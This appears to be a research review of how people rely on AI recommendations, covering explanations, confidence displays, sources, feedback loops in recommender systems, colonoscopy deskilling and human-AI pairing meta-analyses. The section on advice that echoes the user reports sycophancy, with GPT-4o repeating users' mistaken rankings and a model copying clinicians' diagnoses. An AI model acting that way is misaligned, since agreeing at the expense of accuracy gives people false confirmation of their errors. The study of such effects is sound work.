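In Palod and colleagues' study, the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was the same whether they saw the model's full reasoning or arguments for and against its answer. The figures therefore don't support as sharp a contrast as the paper draws when it concludes that only the arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the reasoning persuaded without informing. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers of both kinds, so they wrongly accepted more answers but wrongly rejected fewer.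 If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, those who saw the full reasoning would judge about 70% of answers correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw both sides. Arguments for and against would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does the most damage. Each condition had only 25 people judging eight answers each, so differences in accuracy of up to about ten percentage points could be due to chance.

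### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation can make a recommendation worth checking by making errors quicker to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

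Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line. In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often they accepted a wrong exit. The largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, were hard to solve alone, but following the line was easy. In these mazes, the line reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but helped no more than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze.

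When the AI chose the wrong exit from a maze, the path it drew crossed a wall. In one version the line turned blue after the crossing, and none of the 15 people who saw it ever accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose how much effort to put into checking, so a good explanation can reduce over-reliance without prompts that force them to stop and reflect.

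When an AI draws its route through a maze, people can easily see if the line crosses a wall. Few explanations expose errors as reliably. A list of the facts that raised a loan applicant's risk score doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Highlighting the positive words in a review saves little effort, because the reader still has to read the rest to see what it left out.

### Stated confidence

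A machine's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

Suppose three machines answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 of them easy for a machine and 50 hard. Each machine gets 45 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones right, but they display different levels of confidence. A person gets 70% of each group right when working alone, and follows a machine whenever its displayed confidence is above 70%.

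| Confidence on easy and hard questions | Calibrated? | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | Yes | 80 |
| 75% and 75% | Yes | 75 |
| 95% and 85% | No | 75 |

With the first machine, the person follows the advice on the easy questions (45 right) and uses their own judgment on the hard ones (35 right). The second machine is also calibrated, but its confidence never shows which answers to doubt. The third is rightly less confident on the hard questions, but its confidence is still so much too high that the person always follows its advice.

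Even the first machine helps only because the person does better than the machine on the hard questions. If the person found the same questions hard and got only half of them right, it would be best to follow the machine every time. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the machine's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Among answers with similar confidence scores, people could not tell which were right.

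Xiong and colleagues found that language models are also often overconfident when they state their confidence in words. Developers can correct a machine's confidence scores by comparing them with its accuracy on separate examples, as Bansal and colleagues did for their review software.

### Wording, sources and contradictions

Most people judge a language model's confidence from its tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The researchers planted errors in many of the explanations and varied how confident the wording sounded, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt".

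Confident wording lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. A survey of trust alone would have missed this effect. But the estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at finding them.

The kind of error affected what people caught more than the tone did. People reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound explanations. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning of the six working models they examined.

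Links to sources can make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
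| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

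Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened at least one source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may arise because more careful people are more likely to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere.

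People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent). One contradictory answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers.

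### When several advisers agree

A person can also ask two systems and see whether they agree. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players. On some questions, each team chose an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations before making a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time.

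Agreement between the AIs strongly influenced the teams. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right.

Agreement could also mislead teams. Teams that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. When one AI repeated a team's own error and the other gave the right answer, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. Language models often make the same mistakes, so treating their answers as independent evidence is another case of correlation neglect.

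Confidence scores did little to help teams settle disagreements between AIs. Asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and another answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. Teams gave confidence as their reason for choosing an answer in only 2.2% of decisions, and they were right in 52.3% of those. Different developers had built the AIs, so a score of 90% from one did not necessarily mean the same as 90% from another.

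The researchers also compared the features of explanations that people accepted with those of explanations that were right. Quotations alone predicted which explanations people would choose with 70% accuracy, and words shared with the question did so with 63%. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%), both as rated by a language model. References to specific evidence in the question predicted both acceptance and correctness. These are correlations from a small group of quiz players, so adding quotations to an explanation might not make people more likely to accept it.

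### Advice that echoes the user

A language model's advice may also depend on what the user has just told it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Because of it, a user who states an opinion before asking for the model's may get the same opinion back instead of an independent one.

When an assistant repeats a person's answers more often, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an assistant on 80%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 62% of questions, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If the assistant instead repeats the person's answer half of the time and otherwise answers independently, they agree on 81% of questions, but the shared answer is right only 78% of the time. If the assistant always repeats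 the person's answer, they always agree, and the shared answer is right 70% of the time, the same as without the assistant.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied whether an AI assistant repeats people's mistakes in real conversations. Sixty people ranked items by how useful they would be in imagined survival situations, discussed the problem with the language model GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. On average, their first rankings contained 2.2 items that experts would not have chosen. For each additional mistaken item in a person's first ranking, the assistant's advice contained an average of 0.26 more mistaken items. When the assistant repeated a larger share of a person's mistakes, its advice and the person's final ranking were worse.

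Repeating a mistaken item lowers the advice's quality score by definition. GPT-4o and the user may also make the same mistakes because some items look useful to both people and language models. The experiment could not test this because it did not include rankings that GPT-4o made without talking to the user. The clinician trial that Everett and colleagues analysed is better evidence of copying, because the model repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second.

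Koyuturk and colleagues also trained about half of the participants to leave their own assumptions out of their questions and to ask for criticism and evidence. The others learned general tips for writing clear prompts. After the specific training, the assistant was much less likely to put a mistaken item exactly where the user had, but it did not repeat significantly fewer of the user's mistakes.

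### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People also judge a recommender by the mistakes they have seen it make. AI systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. A person who sees a system fail at an easy task might reasonably wonder what else it can't do. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, most people could spot the machine's errors on book reviews unaided, and explanations did not make them more likely to accept wrong advice on that task. The researchers suspected that people had learned from the obvious mistakes to rely on the machine less.

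*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

The average bid fell as people saw more errors, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rates they had just seen, a chance to use the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore lowered their bids much less than the difference in performance would justify, though they may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions for the tool.

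Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. In earlier studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, people had rated systems as less accurate after errors on easy tasks. Participants here also lowered their opinion of AI's usefulness slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, but this did not clearly affect what they would pay. The average bid measures how much people relied on the tool overall, but not whether they learned to avoid it for the kind of diagram it got wrong.

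## How errors pass between people and recommenders over time

A person who uses the same recommender every day learns from it, including from its mistakes. Developers also often retrain the recommender on its users' choices. A wrong recommendation can then lead to a wrong choice, which enters the training data as a correct answer and makes the retrained system more likely to repeat the recommendation. For example, a radiologist who accepts a false diagnosis from the software writes it in a report, and a hospital may use that report to train the next version.

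### Making the machine's errors without the machine

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants saw images of supposed tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. A simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, all of which were 40% dark and 60% light. These ten were harder than most, but people without the AI got nearly all of them right.

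In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In the next two experiments, participants also classified new samples after the researchers switched the AI off. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with medical students in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong.

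| | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (199 people) | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| Third experiment (197 people) | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students (86) | 35% | 26% | 1% |

In the third experiment, half the participants worked alone before they got the AI's advice. This practice did not protect them. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the advice appeared. Noticing some errors was not enough either, since about 81% of all participants in the experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

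When samples were half dark and half light, so that neither answer was right, medical students who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its usual error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for students who had not used it. People may have been slow to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, but that would not explain this difference. The students seem to have learned something from the AI, though perhaps not a specific rule about one kind of sample. They may have learned to favour one diagnosis whenever they were unsure, because the AI gave it for 40 of the 60 samples when only 30 should have received it.

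The medical students who had used the AI also seemed to keep a small benefit. Afterwards, they made almost no errors on the kinds of samples it had classified correctly, while the other students made errors on 2% of them. But those who had used the AI made more errors overall, about 1.3 per student over the 20 unaided samples that had a right answer, compared with 0.35 for the others. The benefit is less certain than the harm because the statistical test treated every decision as independent, and a few careless students could account for most of the 2%.

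Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, and the unaided test came straight after the aided one, so these experiments don't show how long the errors would last in a job with feedback. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings can reduce the effect.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

People may misinterpret feedback that should help them unlearn a machine's mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

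The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Right answer |
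|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' choices made the labels look right. With the working drug, an average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second. A doctor who compared the two groups would conclude that the AI was right, although the first group recovered more often only because more of its patients were treated. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare only treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

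With the useless drug, the groups recovered equally often overall, but doctors saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and only eight "less sensitive" ones. People who count these recoveries without asking how many patients recover untreated will overrate the drug, especially for the group they treat most. Doctors who treated more patients in a group did tend to rate the drug as more effective for that group, with a correlation of 0.57 for "less sensitive" patients and 0.23 for "highly sensitive" ones.

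The doctors had better reason to trust the labels than to trust the drug. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily produce a 14-point difference in recovery, so one doctor's experience was weak evidence against the AI, which the doctor might reasonably have assumed someone had tested. But in the second experiment, each doctor also saw roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at about the same rate, which is hard to reconcile with effectiveness ratings of 68 and 47.

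These doctors had no medical knowledge to draw on, since the disease and the drug were fictitious. The experiments also don't show that the pattern depends on the labels coming from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), where they did not present the labels as an AI's work.

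### How a small human bias can grow

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes how an error passed from people to a machine and back to other people. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

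The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Suppose the answers contain no usable information about the faces, but 53% of them are "more sad". A classifier that always answers "more sad" will match 53% of the answers, while one that randomly gives that answer 53% of the time will match only about 50%. Training for accuracy therefore favours always answering "more sad". When the researchers trained the classifier on random answers with a three-point bias, it answered "more sad" for every group. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, its bias was also three points.

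A new set of participants then judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the classifier's answer after each of their own. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted, from "more sad" 50% of the time before they had seen any of the classifier's answers to 61% by the last block of trials.

People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased, and changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the label, the researchers mislabelled each source. Bias grew to 55% both when participants saw the classifier's answers labelled as a person's and when they saw people's answers labelled as an AI's. The classifier's more consistent bias and people's greater willingness to follow answers labelled as an AI's therefore both seem to contribute to the growth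 in bias.

The experiment did not close the loop, because nobody retrained the classifier on the newly biased people. A simple model shows what might happen if they did. Let h be the human bias, k the factor by which the machine multiplies it, and s the share of the gap between their own bias and the machine's that people close:

next human bias = h × [1 + s × (k − 1)]

In the experiment, k was about 5 (the bias grew from 3 points to 15), and people on average took on about 40% of the machine's bias. At these values, a 3-point bias becomes 7.8 points after one round and about 20 after two. This isn't a forecast, because the real multiplier would change from round to round and the bias can't exceed 50 points. To stop the growth at these values, feedback or some other correction would have to remove more than 62% of the bias each round. Participants who judged faces alone, without a machine,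 lost most of their initial bias with practice.

Accurate machines can improve people's judgment in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. They gave each answer before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised their own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to people's starting points, the two algorithms influenced them about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

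Glickman and Sharot also tested a working system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Participants who saw these pictures began to pick a white man more often when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, while participants who saw abstract patterns did not.

### What clicks leave out

Shops, video sites and news feeds retrain their recommenders on what people click, watch and buy. These systems learn from far more decisions than a hospital could supply, but each decision is only an indirect sign of what the person wanted.

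Position is one reason, because people look at the top of a list first and often stop there, so products near the top get more clicks for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) swapped the top two results of some web searches, and participants still tended to click whichever came first. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) studied hotel searches on Expedia, which had shown some customers the hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but among hotels they had clicked on, it did not make them more likely to book. Bookings therefore reveal more than clicks about what customers prefer, though position still affects bookings by influencing which hotels customers look at.

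Habit is another reason. Someone who opens a video app whenever they are bored generates viewing data without deciding that the videos are worth their time. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to reduce their social media use for a while, and participants' use stayed lower after the payments ended. Many participants also set limits on their future screen time when given the option. From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

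Acting on impulse can make people's behaviour even less representative. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compared two Facebook recommenders. People react to posts in the News Feed quickly and with little thought, but choose more deliberately when Facebook suggests new friends. The News Feed was less likely to show people posts by friends from another ethnic or religious group, while the researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. This fits the idea that systems trained on snap reactions learn prejudices that people would not act on if they stopped to think. But the two recommenders differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove it.

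Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) formally modeled the problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Each user has an impulsive side, which wants the next item now, and a reflective side, which weighs whether continuing is worthwhile. Sometimes the impulsive side decides, and the user carries on even though the reflective side would have stopped. The paper's term for the content's power to cause this is "moreishness".

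A simplified example shows how counting views can mislead a platform. Suppose two video feeds each have one video worth watching, after which the user's reflective side would always stop. After each video, the user's impulsive side takes over with probability p and the user watches another. The average number of videos watched is 1 / (1 − p). If p is 0.2 for the first feed and 0.8 for the second, the averages are 1.25 and 5 videos. A platform that measures value by the number of videos watched would rate the second feed four times as highly, although both offer one worthwhile video and the second wastes more of the user's time.

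In the full model, a user who foresees this may stop visiting. Making content harder to stop watching can therefore increase viewing until the user suddenly leaves, and the platform gets little warning from viewing figures. The platform also can't solve the problem by collecting more of the same data, because long sessions can come from either good content or content that is hard to stop watching.

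### A ranking error that feeds itself

Suppose a shop's software ranks products by how often people click on them. Of the people who notice product A, 10% click on it. Product B is better, and 12% of those who notice it click. But the software has estimated these rates from a few early visits as 11% for A and 10% for B, so it puts A first and B second. Everyone notices the first product, 40% notice the second and 10% notice the tenth. Each round has 1,000 shoppers.

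| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated click rate at the start | 11% | 10% |
| Round 1: position | 1st | 2nd |
| Round 1: shoppers who notice it | 1,000 | 400 |
| Round 1: clicks | 100 | 48 |
| Estimate after round 1 | 10% | 4.8% |
| Round 2: position | 1st | 10th |
| Round 2: shoppers who notice it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Round 2: clicks | 100 | 12 |
| Estimate after both rounds | 10% | 3.0% |

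The software divides clicks by the number of shoppers, instead of by the number who noticed the product. After the first round, B's estimate drops below those of eight other products, so B falls to tenth place, where even fewer people notice it. An initial gap of one percentage point in A's favour has grown to seven, although B is the better product. A million shoppers per round would produce the same estimates, because more data doesn't correct for dividing by the wrong number.

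Developers can correct for position by dividing clicks by the number of people who probably noticed the product. In the first round this gives 48 / 400 = 12% for B, the right answer. The shop can find out how many people notice each position by occasionally shuffling the order, but some customers will then see a worse list. Dividing clicks this way doesn't correct for impulse, because a misleading picture attracts clicks from people who notice it in any position.

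Asking people what they think avoids some of these difficulties, but a displayed prediction can influence the answer. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of the film site MovieLens to rate films they had rated before. They sometimes showed users a predicted rating one star too high or too low, and the new ratings moved towards it. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) found the same kind of anchoring in people who had just watched a television programme. In another experiment, with jokes, larger distortions in the displayed rating produced larger shifts in people's own ratings.

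Anchored ratings also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If someone who would have given a film three stars sees a prediction of four and gives it three and a half, the recorded error is half a star instead of one. The system then learns from the inflated rating and may recommend the film to people with similar tastes.

### From simulations to real feeds

Researchers can seldom watch a commercial recommender through many rounds of retraining, so they simulate it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These users chose items based partly on their own incomplete knowledge and partly on the recommendations, and the recommenders retrained on those choices. The users' choices became more alike than their preferences justified,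 and this did not make the users better off. The result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people respond to recommendations, so it shows that such a loop can occur but not how large its effect is on any real site.

Field studies show parts of the feedback loop between people and recommenders. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which predicted clicks, replies and similar reactions, showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, so their reactions were a poor guide to what they wanted to see.

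Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that a feed can keep affecting people after they stop using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people more active and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching away from it did not reverse the change. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed. The platform also uses follows to choose what to show next, so a recommendation can produce the evidence that later seems to justify it.

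Neither study measured what happened when the platform retrained on the behaviour its own feed had produced. Both support the links between clicks, recommendations and later choices, but the size of the full loop's effect remains unknown.

### When the right answer is what someone wants

A tumour is present or absent whatever the radiologist thinks, but whether a film recommendation was correct has no such independent answer. Someone might click on a film, abandon it after ten minutes, give it four stars because they thought it was worthy, and say a week later that they wished they had watched something else. These responses conflict, and any of them could be used to judge the recommendation.

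What people say they want isn't always the better standard, because they may describe the person they would like to be or forget how much they enjoy something undemanding. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences, it contained less anger and hostility, but it could also show people more of their own side's views.

The recommendation may also change the preference. If a music service plays someone an unfamiliar style until they like it, the early recommendations were wrong by their old taste but right by their new one. The service may have helped them discover something or worn down their resistance, and their later clicks look the same either way. The selective-outcome problem makes this worse, because a shopper who is happy with a purchase never learns whether a product further down the list would have been better.

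Some recommendations still fail by almost any standard, such as when a shopper returns a coat because it doesn't fit or a viewer leaves because the thumbnail misrepresented the video. In other cases, calling a choice over-reliance requires deciding whether to go by the person's judgment at the time or their judgment on reflection.

### Losing the skill to work alone

A recommender can also weaken people's unaided judgment without teaching them anything false, if they stop practising or paying attention. This is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

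In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then had it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

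The study was observational, so changes other than the introduction of AI may have contributed to the decline. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had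 caused the decline.

When endoscopists used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the endoscopists had become worse at working alone and that the software only partly made up for it. If so, some randomised trials have exaggerated the software's benefit, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already harmed.

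"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for a change within three months among doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. They might have kept the ability to find adenomas but searched less carefully on days without the software. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

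| | Before | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from those before. For the inexperienced endoscopists, the apparent gain almost disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between individual endoscopists. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Everyone in this group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

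For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. The software had not improved this group's detection, which suggests they may not have relied on it much.

The two studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues tested endoscopists after they no longer had the software, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. They also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so they could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

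A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that detection without AI did not decline, and that endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. But the software's developers were part of the research team, and the doctors may have improved over three years for other reasons. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 were experienced.

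Any loss of unaided skill would also matter for the next recommender. Pathologists can confirm the growths that endoscopists remove, but a growth that both the endoscopist and the software miss leaves no record. If developers train new software only on what endoscopists found, the training data will include few of the growths that endoscopists learned to overlook while using the earlier software.

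## Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Comparing the pair with the person alone shows whether the recommender helps. Complementarity is a harder test because the pair must also beat the recommender alone. In four of the seven clinical studies described earlier, the pairs did better than the person alone but no better than the recommender alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people working with an AI beat the better of the two on one task but not on the other. Both tasks used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs.

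| | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made people more accurate on both tasks. But a website removing fake reviews would have done better to let the AI decide alone, while a birdwatching society would have done best with the pair. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the AI alone is not an option, so the relevant comparison is still with people alone.

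### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 results, which the researchers combined in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across studies.

They put different tasks on one scale using an effect size called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary) and corrected slightly for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

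| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

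If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average pair would score about 6 points above the unaided person and about 2 points below the better of the person and the AI working alone.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, lists classifying deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples. In creation tasks, people produced something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The press release describes pairs as often better at creative work than either people or AI alone, but the average gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero. There is stronger evidence that pairs did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks.

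The pair's performance depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The average loss therefore depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. If pairs gained 0.46 wherever the person was better and lost 0.54 wherever the AI was better, the AI must have been better in roughly 70% of the results to produce an average of −0.23. A mix with more results where the person was better could have produced an average gain.

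The average is also a poor forecast for any one workplace, because nearly 98% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. Most experiments measured overall accuracy, so a pair that made more mistakes but avoided the most dangerous ones would have appeared to lose. The loss is fairly robust, staying between −0.19 and −0.28 when the researchers left out any single result, experiment or paper. The estimated benefit over people alone may be too high, since there were signs that journals favoured studies that found a benefit.

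*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI systems in these experiments were classifiers, and that the experiments came before today's leading language models.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

In most of these experiments, participants never found out whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis first posted in December 2025, examined whether this lack of feedback explains the losses.

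The typical experiment in the 74 papers had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case. The table gives the average effect size (g) for the pair compared with the better of the two, with 95% intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
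| AI explained its recommendations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and both intervals for feedback include zero. No experiment had varied feedback alone, so other differences between the papers could explain the effect. Its direction stayed the same, however, when the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics one at a time.

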